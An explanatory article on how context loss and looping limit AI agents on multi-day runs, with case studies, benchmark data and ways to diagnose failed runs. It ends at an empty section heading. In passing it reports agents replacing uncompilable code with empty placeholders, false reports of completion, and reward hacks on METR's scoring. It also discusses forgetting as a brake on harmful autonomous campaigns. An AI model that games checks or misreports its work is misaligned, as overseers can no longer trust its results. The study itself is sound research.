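# How context loss and looping limit AI agents that work for days, and how to forecast those limits

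## What a multi-day agent run involves and what a forecast must specify

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers now leave agents to work for hours or days on software, research and business tasks. Two faults typical of such long runs limit how long an agent can usefully work. One is context loss, where information that the agent once had and still needs is missing from the text it can take into account, or is there but the agent fails to use it. The other is looping, where the agent repeats actions or plans without progress, often because it has lost or ignored earlier results. Forecasters who study the risks of AI want to know how fast agents' useful working time is growing, because some of the harms they worry about would take an agent days or weeks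 of linked work.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company wants to move a large program from one programming language to another, and it gives an agent the first file. Software called the scaffold, or harness, runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and determines what input it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the server that runs the model, and the server converts the text into tokens, which are pieces of words. The model then produces tokens that form either a final message for the user or a request for a tool, such as one to open the file. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and submits the longer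 prompt. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one user instruction, and it ends when the model produces a message with no tool request.

The agent's working memory of the job is a written record that grows with every action, and the model takes the whole record as input in each cycle. If each cycle adds *a* tokens, the record after *n* cycles is *an* tokens long, but the model's total input has been roughly *an*²/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a cycle, 500 cycles produce a record of 500,000 tokens and a total input of about 125 million. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. According to Bolin, this makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the record's length instead of with its square.

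Reuse does not ease the other limit, the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, a guide for software engineers, points out that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before it is full. To make room, Codex uses compaction. Once the record passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a much shorter substitute, and the agent continues from that. In an early version, the substitute was a summary that the model wrote on request.

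Context loss can occur at this point. Suppose that in its third hour the agent works out that one part of the old program must never release a certain block of memory, because another part does so later. The summary leaves this out. In the ninth hour the agent writes code that releases the block twice, and the new program crashes. It then tries a repair that already failed in the fifth hour, because the summary left out that failure too. If the agent keeps repeating failed repairs, it is looping. A fresh session is worse off, since it starts with no record at all. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive each time knowing nothing of the previous shift. Developers therefore add notes, summaries and retrieval tools, together known as memory scaffolding, to agents' scaffolds.

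A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can restart work after an error. In Osmani's example, an agent processes 200 documents over four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a checkpoint, it has to start again from the first document.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real job of this kind from May 2026, in which agents moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the Zig language to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and the port took 11 days from start to merge. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made Claude, the model used, so this is an insider's account.) No single agent held the project in its context window. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude wrote the outcome into a guide. Agents then compiled a second file on how long each piece of data must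 stay in memory, and later agents worked from both. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once.

Each saved state was a commit, an entry in the project's version history, and the agents made 6,502 of them. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a workspace began interfering with one another's work by running commands that shelve or discard uncommitted changes. Sumner had the instructions changed so that an agent could only commit specific files. Much of the agents' work was rereading. They took in about 78 billion tokens, most of them reused, and wrote 690 million, or roughly 113 read for every one written. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the new version has run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since June 17.

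### Four measures of length

"Eleven days" measures elapsed clock time, which is the easiest figure to report and probably the least informative. In 11 days, 64 agents can do up to 704 agent-days of work, but they can also do almost none, because some scaffolds pause an agent for hours while it waits for a person's approval, and those hours count as elapsed time.

The number of steps or tokens is a closer measure of the strain on memory. Each step can introduce an error, and each token takes up room in the context. A total can still mislead, because 69 million tokens in a single thread would strain an agent more than 690 million tokens spread over many short-lived agents would strain any one of them.

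Skilled-human working time measures the size of a task, not the agent's effort. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, though people regularly misread it that way. METR, the nonprofit evaluator behind the measure, explicitly rejects that reading in its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

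METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Sumner thinks the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, but much of the work could be divided by file, so it would be wrong to credit the model with a three-year time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) suspects that most very large software projects can similarly be split into tasks of a few weeks each.

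A forecast must also specify how long the agents work without human help. Sumner monitored the agents on most of the 11 days, reading output and having the instructions rewritten when something went wrong. At one stage, agents "fixed" functions that would not compile by replacing them with empty placeholders, until Sumner gave the reviewing agents a rule against long excuses for workarounds. In everyday use, unattended stretches are much shorter than the famous runs suggest. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey of the field, cites an Anthropic study in which the longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code rose within three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. Another approach is to count human time directly, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up a program with an AI model's help,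 however long the machines ran.

A second case shows how much the measures can differ. MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, requires agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) specifies that no human takes part. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours.

| Measure | Bun port (Sumner) | gotree (Epoch AI) |
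|---|---|---|
| Elapsed clock time | 11 days | 14 hours |
| Tokens or cost | 690 million tokens written; about $165,000 | $251 |
| Skilled-human working time | 3 engineers for about a year (estimate) | 2–17 weeks (estimate) |
| Time without human help | Sumner monitored on most days | The whole run |

At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, so each hour of the gotree run replaced about 6 to 49 hours of human work. At the same pace, a five-hour run would do between four working days and six weeks of human work. The range is wide because nobody has timed an engineer doing the same task.

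Long runs can also achieve little. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small office vending business for a month, managing stock, prices and suppliers. Osmani considers that first phase an instructive failure and notes that a second went much better. An agent that spends five days watching a quiet data feed, or retrying one broken repair, achieves next to nothing. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a single MirrorCode attempt that cost $2,600 and notes that every model still fails on the most complex programs. A long run is evidence of a large budget and a scaffold that does not crash, but it doesn't show that the agent got the work done.

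### Forgetting as a brake

The first widely used AI agents struggled to last for minutes. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists took up Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, free scaffolds that ran OpenAI's models in a loop, gave them a goal and let them write their own to-do lists. Users soon reported agents that kept repeating the same web search or revising a plan without carrying it out. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, some 6,000 English words, so a few web pages were enough to crowd out the record of what the agent had done. *Long-Horizon Autonomy* puts the time horizon of that period at about four minutes. By November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In 2023, forgetting had seemed like a lasting limit because users could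 not change the size of a model's context window, and because Auto-GPT looped even with a long-term memory store, which suggested that the problem was more than missing software.

The early experience lends some support to the idea that forgetting and looping unintentionally limit harmful campaigns. A campaign is a sequence of linked actions towards one harmful goal, continued over hours, days or longer. The argument is that an agent that loses track of its task after a few hours cannot complete a three-week fraud or intrusion by itself, even if every deliberate safeguard has failed. Because no developer designed this limit, none has a reason to maintain it, and the companies that sell agents are all working to remove the faults it depends on.

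The claim depends on several conditions. Agents must lose track of their work over the length of a campaign, even with the best scaffold an attacker could obtain, which may be better than the one in a published test. The campaign must also require continuous context. If someone can divide it up as Sumner divided up Bun, short-lived agents with good shared notes might be enough. Cotra considers the general version of this possibility, in which agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks it probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Finally, memory must be the limit that the campaign reaches first. If the campaign would fail anyway for lack of skill or money, or because the victims notice, better memory changes little. A human operator who checks in every few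 hours to restart a stuck agent can also overcome the memory limit, so the claim is most plausible for agents that work entirely alone.

### What a usable forecast names

A usable forecast names the model, the scaffold, the type of task, the success level, the budget, the human help allowed and the date. The prediction that "agents will be able to work for a week by 2028" leaves out most of these details. It cannot turn out false, because agents can already run for a week in one sense but not in another.

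A forecast must specify both the model and the scaffold, because a result for one pairing is rather weak evidence about another. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared the end of its context window, and that engineers added resets to the scaffold to compensate. Such fixes rely on assumptions about a particular model's weaknesses and become outdated when the next model arrives.

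The type of task can change an agent's time horizon more than a year of progress does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing for a position, and the benchmark horizons are inferred from a general index of model ability, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Cotra saw a gap in the other direction in March 2026. The leading model then had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but agents already seemed to be past 100 hours on extremely well-specified software jobs.

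A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's success rate on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. An attacker who can make many attempts at a harmful campaign may therefore accept a low success rate on tasks where results vary, but retrying will not help with tasks that the agent always fails.

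A forecast must specify the agent's budget, because a small one can end a run before the agent has had a serious try. Many software benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10 of computing, according to Epoch AI. That limit would have ended the gotree run almost immediately. The forecast must also specify what human help is allowed, including whether a person may restart the agent, answer its questions or correct its plan.

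On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66, and in March she raised her forecast to over 100. November's 27-hour result is close to her January forecast, but Kinniment and colleagues obtained it on a new and harder set of tasks, so it does not show which of her two forecasts was better. A forecaster can guard against such changes by fixing the task set as tightly as Epoch AI does for its MirrorCode leaderboard, which uses 15 named programs in two languages each, with three runs per task.

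A forecast with all these parts might read, "By December 31, 2027, the best publicly available model, running in its maker's own coding scaffold, will succeed in at least 80% of attempts to port programs that a skilled engineer would need 160 hours to port. Each attempt may cost at most $5,000, and the model may receive no human message after the first instruction."

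## Telling context loss and looping apart from other failures

Suppose an agent attempts one of those 160-hour ports and fails after two days. If the scaffold dropped a note that the agent still needed, better memory scaffolding might save the next attempt, and a forecaster should expect such failures to become rarer as scaffolds improve. If the agent chose an unworkable design in the first hour, even perfect recall would not have prevented the failure. Both runs end with a broken program, so they get the same score. To tell them apart, someone has to read the record of each run and, where possible, rerun part of the job.

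### How to read a failed run

Anyone diagnosing a failure needs both the full log of the run and the exact prompt the scaffold sent to the model at each step. After a compaction, the two differ, and a fact that is easy to find in the log may have been missing from the prompt for hours.

The last error in a run often results from an earlier problem, so it is better to look for the turning point, the earliest step after which the run never gets back on course. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 agent runs and illustrated most of their failure types with only a few steps around this point. They argue that even in a long task, the agent usually breaks a constraint or enters a loop within a short stretch.

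The reader then asks what information would have led the agent to act correctly at that step. If the agent never obtained it, the failure came from the plan, a misread instruction or an unchecked assumption, not from memory. If the agent once had it but the prompt no longer contained it, the scaffold had removed it. If the prompt still contained it, the agent failed to use it.

An evaluator can form a hypothesis by reading the transcript, then test it with replays. The evaluator restores a checkpoint from just before the turning point, changes one thing in the prompt and lets the agent continue. Because results vary between attempts, the test takes perhaps ten replays with the change and ten without.

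| Failure | Cause | Signs in the record | Separating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cut out | The scaffold dropped something the agent still needed, or a summary left it out | The fact is in the log but not in the prompt; the agent looks it up again or contradicts it | Restore the fact where it used to be |
| Information present but unused | The model gives too little weight to a fact far back in a long prompt | The fact is in the prompt, and the agent acts against it | Repeat the fact right beside the current step |
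| Looping | The agent has lost or ignored earlier results, or is copying its own pattern | Same action, same result, no change in files or pages | List the failed attempts before the next action; if the loop continues, delete the repeats from the prompt |
| Self-conditioning | The model's own errors in its context make new errors likelier | New errors become more frequent on steps that are no harder | Correct the old errors while keeping the prompt the same length |
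| Drift from the goal | A sub-task or new material displaces the original goal | The actions make sense, but for some other goal | Restate the original goal |
| Bad plan | The agent chose the wrong steps or the wrong order | The plan is already wrong while the prompt is still short | Give the agent a correct plan |
| False report of completion | The agent judges its own work and nothing outside checks it | The final message contradicts the files or test results | Check the result independently |

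Several of these failures can occur in the same run, and one can lead to another. An agent that loses a test result may repeat the test, fill its context with failures and then start copying them.

### Lost summaries and rising turn counts

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear case of information being cut out. The paper reports training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to do jobs in a Linux terminal that could take more than 300 tool calls. In one series of training runs, the scaffold requested summaries that were too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. The system still produced runs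 and rewards as usual.

A mismatch of settings caused all this, so it isn't evidence of a limit of the model. In most failed runs, it is harder to tell the effects of the setup from the limits of the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, found no controlled comparison that separates a model's own ability from what the scaffold does to make up for its weaknesses. The survey calls separating the two the field's most consequential open measurement problem.

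The rise from 22 turns to 30 was not enough to identify the cause. Yang and colleagues point out that agents may take more turns because they are doing useful extra work, because the reward encourages repetition, or because they have lost their context. An agent that had learned to test its work before finishing could easily show the same increase. Penalizing long runs, the obvious response, would not have fixed the broken summaries.

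Long runs also tend to mix progress with waste. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on 77 terminal tasks, and many runs kept improving late into the task, including some that never passed. Yet a large share of the total cost went on the final hour of runs that ended unsolved. Checking whether each turn changed a file, passed a new test or ruled out something new can help separate progress from waste. If compaction is causing the agent to repeat old work, the repeated turns should cluster just after each compaction. If they are spread evenly through the run, another explanation is more likely.

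### Failures with the information still in the prompt

Agents also loop when nothing has been cut from their context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and sorts the failures into six clusters, one of which is decline over long tasks. In one study it cites, web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when the same task was part of a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. Judging by the traces, the agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, and failure to retrieve a fact was a smaller problem. In another study, coding agents reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries that crowded the context further.

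Albayaydh and colleagues ran no experiments, and only six of the 27 papers they reviewed deal mainly with long tasks, so the review adds breadth more than new evidence. It is useful here mainly for its warning that a larger context window would not have fixed these loops.

The log alone may not show which kind of forgetting occurred. In an illustrative trace from Wang and colleagues, a shopping agent reads that its latest cancelled order came to $365.42, moves to another page, and then decides to open the account page to find the total. The log would look the same whether the scaffold had dropped the figure or the model had overlooked it, and only the prompt for that step would show which happened. In a similar trace, the agent states the total and says it will report it after visiting the video games page, but it is still browsing when it reaches its 60-step limit. Memory scaffolding could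 not have helped in that case, because the agent clearly had the figure.

### Self-conditioning

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for it. The researchers measured how long a model can carry out a task when it is given the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7.

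All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, task accuracy (the share of attempts with no mistakes so far) fell below 50% for even the best of them, Qwen3-32B (an open model from Alibaba). Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a constant error rate compounds over many turns. But accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so that one mistake did not make every later answer count as wrong. Models did lookups alone and additions alone almost perfectly, and their accuracy fell only when they had to carry a total forward.

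Accuracy could have been falling because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Adding errors did not change the length, so any further drop must come from the errors. Smaller models showed both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length was largely not a problem for them, at least up to that point. They were still prone to self-conditioning, because their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

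The effect was largely absent in thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the history. The scaffold may also help by removing old reasoning from the history, so that the model starts each turn fresh. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

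Since thinking models now run most serious agents, self-conditioning in this strict sense is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. Its frequency in real tasks is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which looping agents also do, and they caution that judging individual steps on these tasks is subjective. I would therefore treat these shares as rough upper limits.

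The same study also reported how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are out of date because developers have replaced all three models. A later test, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), had a model compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the ones before. The paper presents its result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of Sinha's findings, but the arithmetic was reliable partly because the test had the model repeat calculations and compare the answers.

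### Wrong values that persist

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) broke a long task into parts and scored each separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. Serval fed the model's own answers back into its context and ran the task 20 times.

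The running count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the runs to 0.011 in the second. The model was no worse late in the runs at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 records earlier. The extra errors came from missed repeats of codes seen much earlier and from false alarms, in which the model flagged a new code as a duplicate. False alarms rose from one in the first half to 39 in the second.

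When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were hardly affected. Serval also changed one count in the history to a number 10 too high, and the model carried the error forward in every run. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new errors and correctly added one to the previous number at each later step. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. When an agent gives a long series of wrong answers, it helps to check whether it is making new mistakes or extending an old one.

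The reminder experiments show that an evaluator who restores a lost fact once in a replay and sees no improvement cannot rule out context loss. With irrelevant text before every record, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in none when an exact reminder of the count came before each record, and in 19 when neutral filler of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error helped much less. Of the 15 runs that needed one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later relapsed. A better test is to repeat the fact at every step and compare the result with filler of equal length.

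Serval also found that the study's original scoring hid some errors. Each answer got only one label, and a wrong count took precedence over a wrong addition, so addition errors went unrecorded on any line where the count was also wrong. Serval rescored each part of every answer separately. The experiments cover one small model on an artificial task, so they are a better guide to method than to how often current agents fail.

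### Drift, bad plans and false reports

An agent that drifts keeps working competently on the wrong thing. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent notices that a file has eight lines when it should have seven, opens the file to find out why, and then starts counting the files in an unrelated system folder. If restating the original goal brings the agent back, it had drifted. If the agent acknowledges the goal but continues the detour, it probably believes the detour is necessary, and the problem is its plan.

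Bad plans usually show early. Another agent, asked for several statistics about high schools in one county, wrote a single database query that counted only the high-poverty schools. It made this mistake at the start, so forgetting earlier work can't explain it. The design of the running-sum experiment suggests testing for such failures by giving the agent the plan and the knowledge it needs, then checking whether it can carry out the plan. If it succeeds, the problem was planning or knowledge. If it still fails, the problem is in execution, and memory may be the cause.

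A false report of completion is easy to detect with an outside check but harder to explain. One cause, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), is that the agent doing the work often also decides whether it is finished. Sometimes the agent has simply misread a result. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent saved a list of files to disk, saw nothing on the screen and answered that there were no files. In other cases, the cause may be context loss, such as when a summary keeps "tests written" but drops "two tests still fail". If the test failures were still in the prompt when the agent announced success, better memory would not have prevented the false report.

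### How common each failure is

Wang and colleagues offer the most detailed count. They took short tasks that agents could already do, then lengthened them by adding steps or joining several together. The tasks covered websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and the agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both well behind today's best models. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language model then read the failed runs and sorted them into seven classes:

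- environment errors, such as missing a change on a page
- misunderstood instructions
- planning errors
- history error accumulation, where early mistakes compound
- memory limitation, where information no longer fits in the context
- catastrophic forgetting, their term for ignoring something that is often still in the context
- false assumptions

To check the method, two experts independently labelled 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84. Forty failures is a small sample for seven classes, some of which are rare.

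Planning errors were the most common failure, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% and 2.2%, respectively. Across task types, memory limitation was most common in operating-system tasks, at 15.1%, and did not occur in the database runs. These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that planning and memory failures both become dominant as tasks grow longer.

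Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports that memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of all failures, but its breakdown by model gives 20.8% and 6.6%, which cannot average to 27.5%. Their average, weighted by the number of failures, is about 15%. One caption also names different, older models.

Wang and colleagues give no share for looping because they spread it across several classes. They treat a repeated failed click as history error accumulation, two agents endlessly relaying messages as a planning error, and infinite repetition in a complex task as a false assumption. They also describe their classes as overlapping, yet the published shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each failed run received one label. A single label can hide a second failure in the same run, as in Serval's original scoring.

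This may partly explain why history error accumulation accounts for only 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere, although other researchers find that similar failures are common. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, attributes between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the model, to errors specific to long tasks. The largest group consists of steps that were correct in themselves but built on a wrong earlier result. Data analysis is especially prone to this because each step uses the results of earlier ones, so neither study's percentages can be assumed to hold for other kinds of work. Both suggest that simple loss of information causes a minority of failures, and that forecasters would be too optimistic to assume that better memory will remove most of them.

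### A worked diagnosis

In the following invented record, an agent has to move 40 old financial reports into a new database and make sure that every total matches the original.

| Step | Event in the invented log |
|---|---|
| 12 | The agent reads that reports from before 2019 use a comma as the decimal sign |
| 140 | It converts a 2017 report, handles the comma correctly and gets the right total |
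| 210 | The scaffold compacts the context; the summary reads "Reports 1–17 converted and checked. Continue with 18." |
| 214 | The agent converts report 18, from 2018, and the total is 100 times too high |
| 215–238 | It changes the rounding rule and reruns the conversion six times, with the same wrong total |
| 239 | It announces that report 18 matches the original |

The turning point is step 214, before the loop of six identical repairs and the false final message. The agent needed to know about the comma at that step. It had known about it at steps 12 and 140, but the prompt at step 214 no longer contained that information, so the leading hypothesis is that compaction removed it.

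Suppose the evaluator restores the checkpoint from step 213 and runs three sets of ten replays. The agent gets the right total in one replay with the prompt unchanged, in one with a neutral sentence added, and in nine with the comma rule restored. That is strong evidence for context loss. It also makes a bad plan an unlikely cause, since the agent's method works once it has the missing fact.

The loop needs a separate explanation because all six failed repairs came after the compaction and were still in the prompt. The agent was either ignoring their results or copying its own pattern. To find out which, the evaluator could replay the run from step 230 with a one-line list of the failed repairs just before the next action, and then with the repeats deleted. The false report is also a separate failure, because the wrong total was visible to the agent when it announced a match. A better summary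 would probably have prevented this run from failing, but the agent could still make the same false claim if it got stuck for another reason.

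## Reading the benchmarks of sustained work

Replaying a failed run can show why one agent failed at one job, but forecasters rely on benchmarks to see how far agents get in general and how fast that is changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt under the same rules. METR's time horizons grade tasks by how long they take skilled people. Simulated businesses, which have no such grading, put an agent in charge of a small company for months of simulated time and record how much money it has at the end.

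### How METR builds a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives one very slow engineer less weight than an ordinary average would. If three engineers take one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

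The people METR times start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knew the project. A two-hour horizon therefore probably corresponds to less than two hours of work for an employee familiar with the project.

To test agents, METR first tries each model on a small practice set and picks a scaffold that suits it. Scaffolds range from research tools such as ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning and tool use, to commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR then launches six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Its method page doesn't specify either limit, but staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. They also look for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the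 task, and rescore those runs.

METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time for a task. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even, so the left side is zero and the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

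A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. The curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it does not directly show when in a long task an agent is likely to fail.

The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so the fit cannot adjust its top and bottom separately. As METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limits, a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks. New successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model does short tasks exactly as well as before. A forecaster who needs high reliability should look at the raw success rates on short tasks as well as the published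 80% horizon.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### The November 2026 results

By early 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. With so few hard tasks left, the data could barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. From May, METR warned that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

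The November update added longer and harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. Twenty-seven hours is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and a model with that horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. Some press coverage rounded the figure up, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week.

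The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is almost no evidence about the speed of progress, because the tasks were different and the interval around the February figure is so wide. The increase is little more than one doubling, while a 3.6-month doubling time would give two and a half.

METR also added tasks that test judgement, where answers can't be checked automatically and real-life feedback would be slow. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier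 was clearly below it.

These tasks are few, and METR has not derived a trend from them. They matter here because better memory would probably not fix this kind of failure. An agent can remember every step of designing an evaluation and still produce one that nobody wants. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is also harder to apply where success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

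A similar gap appears between benchmark tasks and the work that AI companies give their own models. Faisal gives the 80% horizons behind Naam's comparison as only about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. METR's earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score, which can pass code that a colleague would send back.

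### Errors in the human times

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks used an expert's value. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, so the 27-hour figure depends largely on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

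*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym in late November, carries the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, whereas METR's own analysis treats each time as exactly known.

Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on horizons by only 14%. A systematic error that made all the human times too long or all too short would be more serious. If that error were as large as the usual difference between two people, it would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although a task that several engineers fail is presumably harder than the successful engineers' times suggest. Taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28–47%.

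The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, mostly because overstating every horizon by the same factor raises the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The error can therefore be large in an estimate of what today's agents can do but fairly small in a forecast of when agents will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace.

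If the same factor applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. This range is a rough illustration, since nobody has repeated the analysis on the November suite.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that could change the slope as well. Stronger engineers would finish sooner than the average engineer, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. This would lower the measured horizons of the newest models in particular, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

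### Errors from the choice of tasks and the curve

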